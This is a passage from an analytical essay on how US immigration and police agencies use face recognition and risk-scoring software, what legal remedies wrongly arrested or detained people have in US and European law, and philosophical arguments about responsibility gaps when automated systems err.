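DHS classes Mobile Fortify as high-impact. CBP operates the app, ICE has access to it, and both have used it since May 2025. An officer uses a phone to photograph a person's face or scan their fingerprints, and the app compares the result with government records to suggest who the person is.

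Face recognition software converts a photograph into a list of numbers that describe the face. It compares this list with those for stored photographs and reports a match if the similarity between two lists exceeds a threshold that someone has to set.

Searching a larger database produces more false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. If it compares a citizen's face with 10 million photographs, none of them hers, it will produce about ten matches, all of them false. If a stricter threshold made false matches a hundred times rarer, the software would still match about one in ten people whose photographs are not in the database to a stranger.

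The app misidentified M-J-M-A twice at Woodburn. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) contrasts these errors with ICE's reported position that a match is a "definitive" determination of immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that an officer may disregard evidence of citizenship, even a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien.

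Thompson opposes the administration and is describing a conversation, which is weaker evidence than a written policy. ICE would also have some reason not to treat a birth certificate as conclusive, since it has no photograph and could belong to someone else. But a face match can be wrong too, and an officer with conflicting evidence ought to look for more, such as fingerprints or a call to a relative. An officer who may ignore the certificate no longer has to resolve the conflict by judging the individual case.

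DHS has defended Mobile Fortify as lawful and said the app uses a high matching threshold. That should reduce false matches, but it does not help someone who has already been falsely matched. In Minnesota, the ACLU has sued over what it calls a pattern of stops without suspicion, arrests without warrants and racial profiling. Its complaint covers the agencies' use of face recognition.

The high-impact label had given little protection by January 2026, when officers had been using the app for about eight months. FedScoop reports that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or its plans for monitoring harm. It had no adequate fail-safe and no process for contesting a match. OMB's deadline for all of this was in April.

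### The case for the tools

ICE often has to find people who have moved since the government last heard from them, in places where the local police may refuse to help. An officer with an old address can frighten a family that has nothing to do with the case. ELITE should reduce such mistakes, because it draws on several sources and favours recent ones. It also shows the officer how uncertain each address is, which is more information than he would get from a tool that simply labelled a car "suspicious". A reliable face match could let a lawful resident who has left her papers at home go within a minute.

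In an internal document that 404 Media obtained, Palantir describes its work for ICE as "intended to promote government efficiency, transparency, and accountability". Its chief executive, Alex Karp, has argued that its products protect civil liberties by ensuring that "the state and its agents can see only what ought to be seen". Without such software, ICE's officers would still have arrest goals, and they might choose neighbourhoods by reputation or by their residents' ethnicity.

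The argument is most persuasive when officers use ELITE to find a particular person. According to the guide, ELITE's purpose is to identify "high-value targets", and sometimes the most dangerous man in a district will be far from any other pin on the map. JB described officers choosing the areas where pins were densest, which helps them make many arrests but is not a good way to find that man.

The claim about transparency would be easier to accept if ICE published figures such as how many of the people arrested in Woodburn had been on a list before the raid, how often an address scored at 60 was right, and how often Mobile Fortify led officers to let someone go. New York City's pension funds own shares in Palantir, and in February 2026 the city's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked the company's board to commission an independent assessment of how its work for DHS affects human rights. Just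 Futures Law has sued ICE to obtain its contracts, training materials and correspondence with Palantir, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

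## Who can be made to answer in law for a wrong decision

The documents that Just Futures Law wants could show how ICE's tools work. Someone who has been wrongly arrested usually also wants money, a corrected record or a change in the rules. The remedies she can get depend on whom she sues, and often on whether she learns that software was involved.

### Evidence found through a wrong record

In the United States, a defendant whom police searched unlawfully can ask the judge to exclude what they found. The Supreme Court has made it harder to get evidence excluded when a mistake in a database led to the search.

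In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), police in Phoenix stopped a man for driving the wrong way, arrested him because a computer showed a warrant, and found marijuana in his car. A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, but its clerk had apparently failed to tell the sheriff's office. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and the police had done nothing wrong.

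In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court extended this to a mistake by police staff. An Alabama investigator asked a neighbouring county whether Bennie Herring was wanted, and its database showed a warrant. Officers arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within 15 minutes the county's clerk discovered that the warrant had been recalled five months earlier. Both sides agreed that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment, but five of the nine justices let prosecutors use the evidence because the error was negligent and isolated.

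The *Herring* majority left an exception for police who are reckless in maintaining their records, and contrasted the case with "systemic error". In *Evans*, Justice O'Connor had similarly written that police could not reasonably rely on a system that routinely led to false arrests and had no means of checking its accuracy. To use this exception, a defendant needs to know how often the database is wrong. Figures such as the 42 per cent of early immigration hits that DHS could not confirm would help, but agencies rarely publish them.

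A computed match may be easier to challenge than an official record. In January 2025 a judge in Cleveland threw out evidence in a murder case because police had obtained a search warrant using a match from Clearview AI, whose software searches photographs collected from the internet. He compared the match to an anonymous tip, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed. The NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, argued that the detective had made false statements in the warrant application, which would make the case different from Herring's, where the mistake was honest.

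### Eight arrests after a face match

Excluding evidence doesn't help an innocent person if police find nothing on her, so she has to sue. Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches are a good test of who pays, because the software's part in them is known. In June 2026, Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* put the number of known American cases at 15 or more. The table shows what had happened to eight people's claims by November.

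| Person and police force | Time held | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | About 30 hours | City paid $300,000 |
| Randal Reid, Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Nearly a week | Sheriff's office paid $200,000 |
| Kylese Perryman, Bloomington, Minnesota | Five days, then 30 days of home monitoring | City paid; amount not reported |
| Jason Killinger, Reno | Several hours | Casino settled; claim against the city undecided |
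| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | 10 hours | Judge dismissed her claim |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Florence, Kentucky | 15 days | Claim against the detective may proceed |
| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Overnight | Sued in June 2026 |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo, North Dakota | More than five months | Sued in September 2026 |

These people found out about the match and found a lawyer, so they probably did better than most. Even among them, the amount each person received bears little relation to the time they lost.

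### The local officer

Federal law lets people sue state and local officers who violate their constitutional rights. But under qualified immunity, an officer does not have to pay damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. If a judge had issued an arrest warrant, the claimant generally also has to show that the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the judge, and that an honest application would have failed.

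Osorio's case shows how someone can get past both obstacles. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's face through recognition software and settled on Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. According to *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, both men were Black and had facial hair, but their heads, haircuts and features were different. Kilmer's warrant application said he had found Osorio's photograph with investigative tools, but did not mention face recognition. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio proved he had been at work in Nebraska.

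In November 2026 the federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer objected that no earlier case had said so. Meredith answered that some violations are too obvious to need a precedent, and gave the example of a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about each passer-by near a robbed bank. He accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but said that an officer who trusts it without question makes much the same mistake.

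Kilmer had also cited a ruling that protected an officer who failed to check information from an FBI file. Meredith thought failing to check an AI match was different. If other courts agree, officers will be able to rely on a colleague's record, as in *Herring*, more readily than on an AI match. But other courts do not have to follow Meredith, who assumed for this ruling that Osorio's account was true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win immunity once both sides have produced their evidence.

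Detroit police arrested Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. They had put her photograph in a lineup after a face search, and the victim had picked her out. She sued and lost because police had the victim's identification as well as the face search result. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, according to White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*. The officer had not known of anything that ruled Woodruff out.

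The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief for the case that a witness identification based solely on a face search is "inherently suggestive". The software looks for people who resemble the culprit, so the witness is likely to pick the lookalike from the lineup, even if that person is innocent. The identification then seems to confirm the match but repeats the same error. Levy's ruling also shows a weakness in a test that depends on what the officer knew, because an officer who stops investigating early will know of less evidence in the suspect's favour.

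Dillon's lawyers are therefore relying on evidence they say the investigating officer already had. They say the first officer to respond used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a screen instead of taking a copy, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). Police searched with that image, and the software reported 93 per cent confidence that the man in it was Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away. A search of licence-plate records had not found his vehicles in the area around the time of the crime. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the investigating officer omitted this search result, the poor quality of the image and Dillon's denial from his warrant application.

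### The police force and the city

A police officer who is sued rarely pays personally. Joanna Schwartz, an American law professor, found in "Police Indemnification" (2014) that governments paid about 99.98 per cent of the money recovered in civil rights cases against police.

A city is liable for an officer's mistake only if the claimant shows that a policy, a custom or a failure to train officers caused it. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams's lawsuit alleged that Detroit had no policy on face recognition when police arrested him in 2020 for a theft from a watch shop, and had not trained officers in the technology's dangers. The city settled for $300,000 in June 2024, Insurance Journal reported in *Detroit Agrees to $300K Settlement in Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation Case* (2024).

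The settlement also bars Detroit police from arresting someone solely because of a face match or a lineup generated from one. The police agreed to review their face-recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and tell a prosecutor about any arrest made without independent evidence, Fortune (2024) reported. Bloomington promised to change how it alerts other agencies about suspects, according to CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology*.

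Whether the city of Reno is liable for Killinger's arrest depends on how it trained its police. A casino's facial recognition software matched Killinger with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger showed a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's, but the officer, Richard Jager, suspected that someone at the state's motor vehicle department was helping him deceive the casino. Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The police had no policy on such matches, and Jager said he had made perhaps hundreds of similar arrests. Those admissions may help Killinger more against the city than against Jager, because they suggest that the problem went beyond one officer.

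A written policy can strengthen a claim against an officer but weaken one against the city. Florence's rules said that a match was only a lead, which helped Osorio argue that Kilmer should have known better. The city could cite the same rules to show that Kilmer had departed from its policy.

People can also ask a court to order an agency to change its practice, as the plaintiffs did in *Velesaca* and *M-J-M-A*. To get such an order, a claimant usually has to show that the agency is likely to harm her again, and a single past arrest may not be enough to show this. An agreement such as the Pasco County settlement can give a court similar power.

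### Federal officers

The law that allows suits against local officers does not cover federal ones. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal narcotics agents who had searched his home and arrested him without a warrant. The Court allowed two more kinds of claim by 1980 and has refused every extension since.

In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border said a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground. The Court held that he could not sue the agent for damages. It reasoned that Congress, not judges, should decide whether to create such claims, especially where border security is involved, and that the agency's complaints procedure was an adequate alternative. Someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies would therefore have little chance of winning damages from the officer who relied on it.

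Someone harmed by a federal agency's wrong decision might sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for wrongs such as false arrest. They must first submit a claim to the agency, and they cannot have a jury or punitive damages. The Act also excludes many decisions that involve official discretion. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), a family sued after FBI agents raided their house by mistake. The agent in charge had used a personal GPS device to find the address. The Supreme Court revived the lawsuit but left a lower court to decide whether the exclusion for discretionary decisions applied.

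If Lopez Belloza sought damages for her deportation, the court might also have to dismiss her claim, because immigration law bars courts from hearing many claims that arise from carrying out a deportation order. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether this bar applies even when the government deports someone while a stay is in force.

### The company that supplied the software

None of the known payments in the eight cases came from a face-recognition software company. Lipps has sued Fargo and a detective but not Clearview AI, although police identified her through its product. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that her complaint cites vendors' disclaimers, which say police must corroborate a match with other evidence. Such terms leave the decision to the customer. They help protect the company and make it harder for an officer to claim he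 did not know the risk.

Product liability law may not help either. In 2017 a New Jersey woman sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after a man released before trial allegedly killed her son. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a "product" under state law, partly because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and partly because it consisted of information and guidance. A company that sells its software might find it harder to make the first argument.

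Trade secrecy can prevent someone from finding out what went wrong. Katyal (2019), in "Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", writes that courts too often refuse defendants access to the source code of programs that produce evidence against them. Rebecca Wexler's "Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets" (2018) describes a similar problem in a parole case. Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS assessment after the parole board refused to release him. He could not prove how much the error affected his score because the company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret.

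Companies have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying their work, but a judge can let the defence examine a program under an order not to disclose it. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court went further than many courts, ruling that a defendant whom police had identified through a facial recognition search was entitled to information about the software, including its error rates.

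### A secret score with warnings

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned the same secret weights as Rodríguez's case. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges connected to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret calculation and that he had a right to an individual sentence.

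Wisconsin's highest court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge would have given the same sentence without the score. It did set limits, though. A judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report that contains the score must also warn the judge that:

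- the company keeps secret how it weighs the answers;
- the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- nobody had yet validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population;
- some studies question whether it overrates the risk of minority offenders;
- developers need to keep monitoring and updating such tools.

The requirement to give independent reasons protects defendants better than the warnings do, because a higher court can check whether the judge gave any. The warnings are the same for every defendant, so a judge cannot use them to work out whether a particular defendant's score of 8 should have been a 5, or how much to subtract for possible racial bias. They also do not give a defendant the weights he would need to show that a mistake mattered. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had struggled to understand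 how COMPAS worked. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### When the score is itself the decision

European law goes further towards making the producer of a score answer for it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. After a bank refused a German woman a loan, she asked for information from SCHUFA, the credit agency that had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision.

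The EU Court of Justice rejected that defence in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have to explain the result, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might help. Rodríguez needed this kind of explanation. If the company claims that explaining the result would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a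 court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

Neither ruling directly covers ordinary police work, because police who process data to prevent or investigate crime come under the separate Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 11 also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but it lets governments authorise them if the law provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. A court could extend the SCHUFA reasoning to a police score that officers almost always follow, because the wording is similar.

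The right to an explanation is harder to apply to policing. The directive gives people a right to see their data but, unlike the GDPR, does not expressly cover the logic of an automated decision. Police can also refuse access to protect an investigation, though the person can then ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf. The GDPR generally does cover visa, asylum and residence decisions, so both judgments matter more for immigration agencies than for the police. Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right, with exceptions, to an explanation of the role that some high-risk systems played in a decision. It will probably have little effect on policing until the postponed rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

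### The legislature

People cannot sue an American legislature for failing to regulate a police tool, but a legislature can give them new grounds to sue others. A 2024 California Assembly bill proposed treating an arrest based only on a face match as a false arrest, with damages of up to $25,000. The state's police chiefs supported the bill, and the ACLU's California branch opposed it. In December 2025, Illinois passed a law that lets people sue officers who violate their constitutional rights during civil immigration enforcement, and the US Justice Department sued to block it.

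In Germany, people can challenge the law that authorises a tool, even if they cannot show that police have used it against them. Hesse's police had been using Palantir's software to search their databases since 2017. Journalists, lawyers and activists, supported by the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), challenged the laws on automated data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. They argued that police databases also contain data on victims, witnesses and people whom officers once happened to meet.

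The Federal Constitutional Court ruled for them in February 2023. It held that combining existing records can intrude on a person's right to control her data, because it produces new knowledge about her. The seriousness of the intrusion depends on how much data police search and which methods they use, and self-learning software is among the more intrusive methods. If a law allows the most intrusive forms of analysis, police need specific signs of a danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. The laws in both states allowed police to search too much data on too little evidence.

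The court struck down Hamburg's provision, which police there had not yet used. It let Hesse keep using its law under temporary restrictions until the end of September 2023. Hesse passed a new version that July, and its police kept the software. Bavaria later introduced its own Palantir system, which the GFF challenged in 2025. Baden-Württemberg changed its police law that year so that its officers could use one too. The ruling made legislatures write narrower rules, but it did not end the practice or compensate anyone the software had wrongly flagged.

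### What a claimant has to know and prove

Only the German complaint can succeed without evidence about the claimant's own case. The other routes work best for people who know that software led officials to them, and parallel construction can keep people from finding that out.

| Route | Possible result | What she needs to know | What she has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude evidence (US) | Prosecutors cannot use it | That a record or match led to the search | The search was unlawful, and the cause was more than isolated carelessness |
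| Sue a local officer (US) | Damages | What the officer knew and told the judge | The officer had no probable cause, and the violation was obvious or clearly established |
| Sue a city (US) | Damages, sometimes new rules | How the police force trains officers and uses the tool | A policy, custom or failure to train caused the harm |
| Sue the US government | Damages | Which agency acted, and how | Officers committed a wrong under state law, and no exception applies |
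| Sue the vendor (US) | Damages, though none in the eight cases | Which product police used and how it failed | The company is legally responsible despite its terms and the police's own decision |
| Challenge a secret sentencing score (*Loomis*) | A new sentence | Her answers, her record and the judge's reasons | The judge relied on false information or gave the score too much weight |
| Use the GDPR | An explanation, human review or compensation | That an organisation scored her | The score strongly influenced a decision that significantly affected her |
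| Challenge a law in Germany | The court strikes down or narrows the law | What the law allows | The law could affect her and permits too great an intrusion |

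## Whether moral responsibility can go missing

A court can decide who must pay for a wrongful arrest without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. Blaming someone means judging that they did wrong and have no good excuse. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams did not require a finding against any particular person, and qualified immunity can protect an officer who behaved badly from having to pay damages.

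Some philosophers think computers can create a "responsibility gap", in which someone is harmed but it would be unfair to blame any person, because a machine's output came between people's actions and the harm.

An invented case helps to test this idea. Police arrest a woman called Marta for driving without a licence and hand her over to an immigration officer. He enters her details into a program that a private company trained on past cases. It rates her as a high risk of absconding and recommends detention, but gives no reasons for the rating. Her file shows a missed hearing. Marta explains that the court moved the hearing and that she attended on the new date. She is right, but a clerk forgot to update the record. A call to the court would confirm her account. The officer may override the recommendation if he writes a justification and his supervisor signs it, but he has a queue of people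 to process and his managers question releases. He detains her. She spends five weeks in custody and loses her job before an immigration judge notices the mistake.

### The argument for a gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a person is responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this rule because their users know what to expect from them. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

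Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory upset this division. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and Matthias thought it unjust to blame anyone for a machine's behaviour they could not control. His other examples were a Mars rover, a program that diagnoses lung cancer and a robot pet. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

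In *Killer robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control what it learns, any more than parents can control their grown-up children. The commander who uses it accepts a risk, like an officer who fires long-range artillery knowing that some shells will miss. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the commander for its choice. Nor can anyone punish the machine unless it can suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths.

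In Marta's case, the argument would be that the officer does not know how the program reached its recommendation, the developers do not control how the agency uses it, and the program is not a moral agent. Nobody would therefore have both the knowledge and the control that blame requires.

Neither Matthias nor Sparrow was writing about detention, and the argument is weaker there. Matthias said that programs built from explicit rules were not a big problem, because people can inspect the rules and correct them. A points table like the one in ICE's detention tool would therefore not create the gap he described, even if the agency kept it secret. Marta's program is harder to inspect, but if the company finished training it before the agency began to use it, it does not keep changing as the lift does. Matthias's cancer program was meant for places with no specialist to check its diagnoses, whereas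 Marta's officer is sitting opposite her and can telephone the court without understanding the model.

Sparrow did consider people who make the final decision, such as a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. He questioned whether we could still blame the pilot if the computer was wrong. But a pilot in combat may have only seconds to decide and no way to question the people in the other aircraft. The officer has more time, and Marta has told him exactly which record is wrong.

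### Blaming the people who adopt the tool

Even if the officer could not have known better, someone chose to give him the program. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but we blame him because he decided to drink and drive. Similarly, managers who buy a program that nobody can explain have helped create the ignorance that is later used as an excuse. Porter's thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems traces responsibility back to the people who decided to delegate. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke's response to Sparrow, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. An immigration agency has a chain of command too, so on this view Marta can blame the managers who adopted the program.

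The managers could foresee that the program would make mistakes, but officers who work without one make mistakes too. To blame the managers, we would have to show that they took an unreasonable risk, perhaps by using the program without testing it or by giving detainees no quick way to correct a record.

Critics have also challenged the gap argument on grounds other than the decision to adopt a tool. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap and thinks our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but thinks we need not worry much about them. Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes. Marta could blame the clerk, the officer, the supervisor and the managers, and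 the managers' fault would not make the officer any less to blame.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even when everyone involved took reasonable care. They think we can accept harm for which nobody is to blame if the makers have reduced the risk as far as technology allows and protected each individual from undue risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this assumes we know what reasonable care is. Engineers have established standards for bridges, but people still disagree about the standards for AI. Marta's case also differs because she bears the risk of wrongful detention for the agency's benefit, while people who cross a bridge accept some risk for their own benefit.

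### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, which can occur even when a system does not learn.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The officer can tell Marta only that the program rated her a high risk |
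| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | The agency says the company's method is secret |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and motivation to fulfil it | The developers think that errors in the records are the agency's problem |

The distinction matters because someone can be to blame even when nobody can explain what happened. Marta may rightly blame the officer for ignoring what she told him and still not know why the program rated her high risk.

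Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing the whole system, including its rules and staff as well as its software, for "meaningful human control", rather than finding a separate remedy for each gap. The system should respond to the relevant human reasons and suit the abilities of the people who work in it. For Marta, this might mean that evidence of her attendance changed the recommendation, and that the officer had time to look for that evidence. They warn against relying on a single technical or legal solution. If the program explained its recommendations, the officer would still lack time to call the court, and a new right to compensation would not make the developers think about bad records. Their proposal is only an outline, but it covers failures that would remain if one person were blamed.

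### Many hands

Blame could be hard to assign in large organisations long before they used AI. In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. In Marta's case the developers trusted the agency's records, the managers trusted the developers, the officer trusted the program and the supervisor trusted the officer. They can all say that their part was small and that they relied on someone else.

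Thompson thought it too simple to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. He wanted to ask whether each official contributed to the harm, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. The officer has little excuse, because Marta told him about the mistake and he chose not to check. The clerk was careless, though she may not have known that her entry would go into a program used to detain people. The developers may have a good excuse if they warned the agency that the program depended on accurate records.

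Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that AI makes the problem worse, because data pass through more organisations and a citizen may not know which one to ask for a correction. Marta could complain to the immigration agency, which might refer her to the court, although the court had nothing to do with the score.

### Rule by nobody

Hannah Arendt, the political theorist whom Weizenbaum quoted, described bureaucracy as "rule by nobody", an intricate system of offices in which no person or group can be held to account. She thought it could still do harm. People under a bureaucracy may not even have anyone to complain to, whereas people under a tyrant at least know whose decisions are making them suffer.

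Arendt still held individuals responsible for what they did as part of a system. Writing about the trials of Nazi officials, she rejected the defence that a man had been only a cog in a machine. A court tries a person, she argued, and can ask him why he became a cog or went on being one. Those crimes were incomparably worse than what happened to Marta, but the officer could face the same question. On Arendt's account, Marta can complain that the system gives her nobody to appeal to and still blame the people who kept it running.

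### Taking the blame for a system

If the newspapers report Marta's case, the agency may say that its program only gives advice and that the officer failed to use his judgement. It could discipline him and leave the program unchanged. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how people assign responsibility after accidents involving complex automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although he had little control over it. This protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary of Elish's work published by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

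Her account differs from the gap argument because someone is blamed, but it is the wrong person. As Green warned, promising a human in the loop makes it easier to misplace blame, because every mistake then looks like an officer's failure to overrule the program.

Whether Marta's officer is a moral crumple zone depends on how much freedom he had. If his supervisor signed most override requests, he could have called the court and released her, and he deserves blame, though not all of it. If the supervisor always refused, or punished officers who asked, the officer had little control and most of the blame belongs to the supervisor and the managers. ICE's officers often overrode their software's recommendations to release people, so they could clearly disagree with it, but that does not show that they could have released someone without repercussions.

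### When discretion moves to the designers

The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described in 2002 how computers had changed who makes an agency's decisions. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and have considerable freedom to decide their cases. In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials enter facts into a computer that guides or limits their decisions. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, software handles routine cases by itself, as when a camera reads a speeding driver's number plate and a computer issues the fine. The important choices in such a system belong to the people who turn the law into software and decide which data it uses.

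Peeters and Schuilenburg apply these ideas to policing and sentencing. Marta's officer works at the screen level, since he still signs the decision. But an analyst he has never met may have chosen the data that led the model to give a missed hearing so much weight, and a manager chose the score at which the program recommends detention. Both choices affect everyone the agency arrests.

On this view, Marta should blame the analyst and the manager for a rule that treats one missed hearing as strong evidence, if they had no good reason for it. Citizens may find it hard to hold such people accountable, because they often work for private contractors and the public rarely sees their work. But the analyst and the manager never met Marta and could not have listened to her explanation, so the officer is still responsible for ignoring it.

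### A framework for public agencies

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that responsibility disappears only if people design an organisation that allows it to. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistakenly treat something, such as a program, as a moral agent. If the officer tells Marta that "the AI decided" to detain her, and his managers accept this, they have created an ethics sink.

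Schmitz and Bryson think a program can never answer for a decision, but their reason differs from Sparrow's. Holding people responsible works partly because they cannot simply switch off their dislike of losing their freedom or their job, whereas a programmer can make software respond to penalties and then delete that response. A person who answers for a decision must therefore both dislike punishment and have some freedom to decide. Someone in a moral crumple zone dislikes punishment but lacks that freedom.

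Their framework sets three conditions for using AI in a public agency.

To have clear and just human lines of accountability, the agency would have to name people who answer for the program, including the parts that contractors supply. Marta's officer could answer for his own decision only if he was really free to override the recommendation.

**People who can verify the output.** Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can often check a program's work without understanding how it operates. If it highlights where two documents disagree, an official can read both. Marta's officer could check the missed hearing this way, but not a prediction that she would abscond. The agency could test such predictions over thousands of cases, and that might be enough, since Schmitz and Bryson allow for a range of certainty agreed in advance. The managers who had seen the results would then have to answer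 for the score.

**No damage to legitimacy or stewardship.** Legitimacy here means carrying out the law faithfully, and stewardship means preserving the state's ability to serve the public over the long term. Schmitz and Bryson think stewardship depends partly on officials with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question a bad instruction. They warn that a government with harmful aims could quickly redirect an agency whose staff all rely on the same system. The software update that halved ICE's releases in 2017 shows how quickly changing a shared system can change an agency's decisions.

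Under the framework, much of the blame for Marta's detention would fall on the people who designed and approved the arrangement, because Schmitz and Bryson regard any design that allows an ethics sink as negligent. They support this with an argument about how bureaucracies should work rather than a trial in an agency, so it is uncertain how well the conditions would work in practice.

The case is harder if everyone met those conditions. Suppose Marta did miss the hearing, the officer checked the record and listened to her, and the agency tested the program properly. The officer detains her, although she would have come to every future hearing if he had let her go. It is hard to blame anyone for that mistake, but she has still lost five weeks and her job. A legislature could compensate her without requiring her to prove that anyone was at fault.
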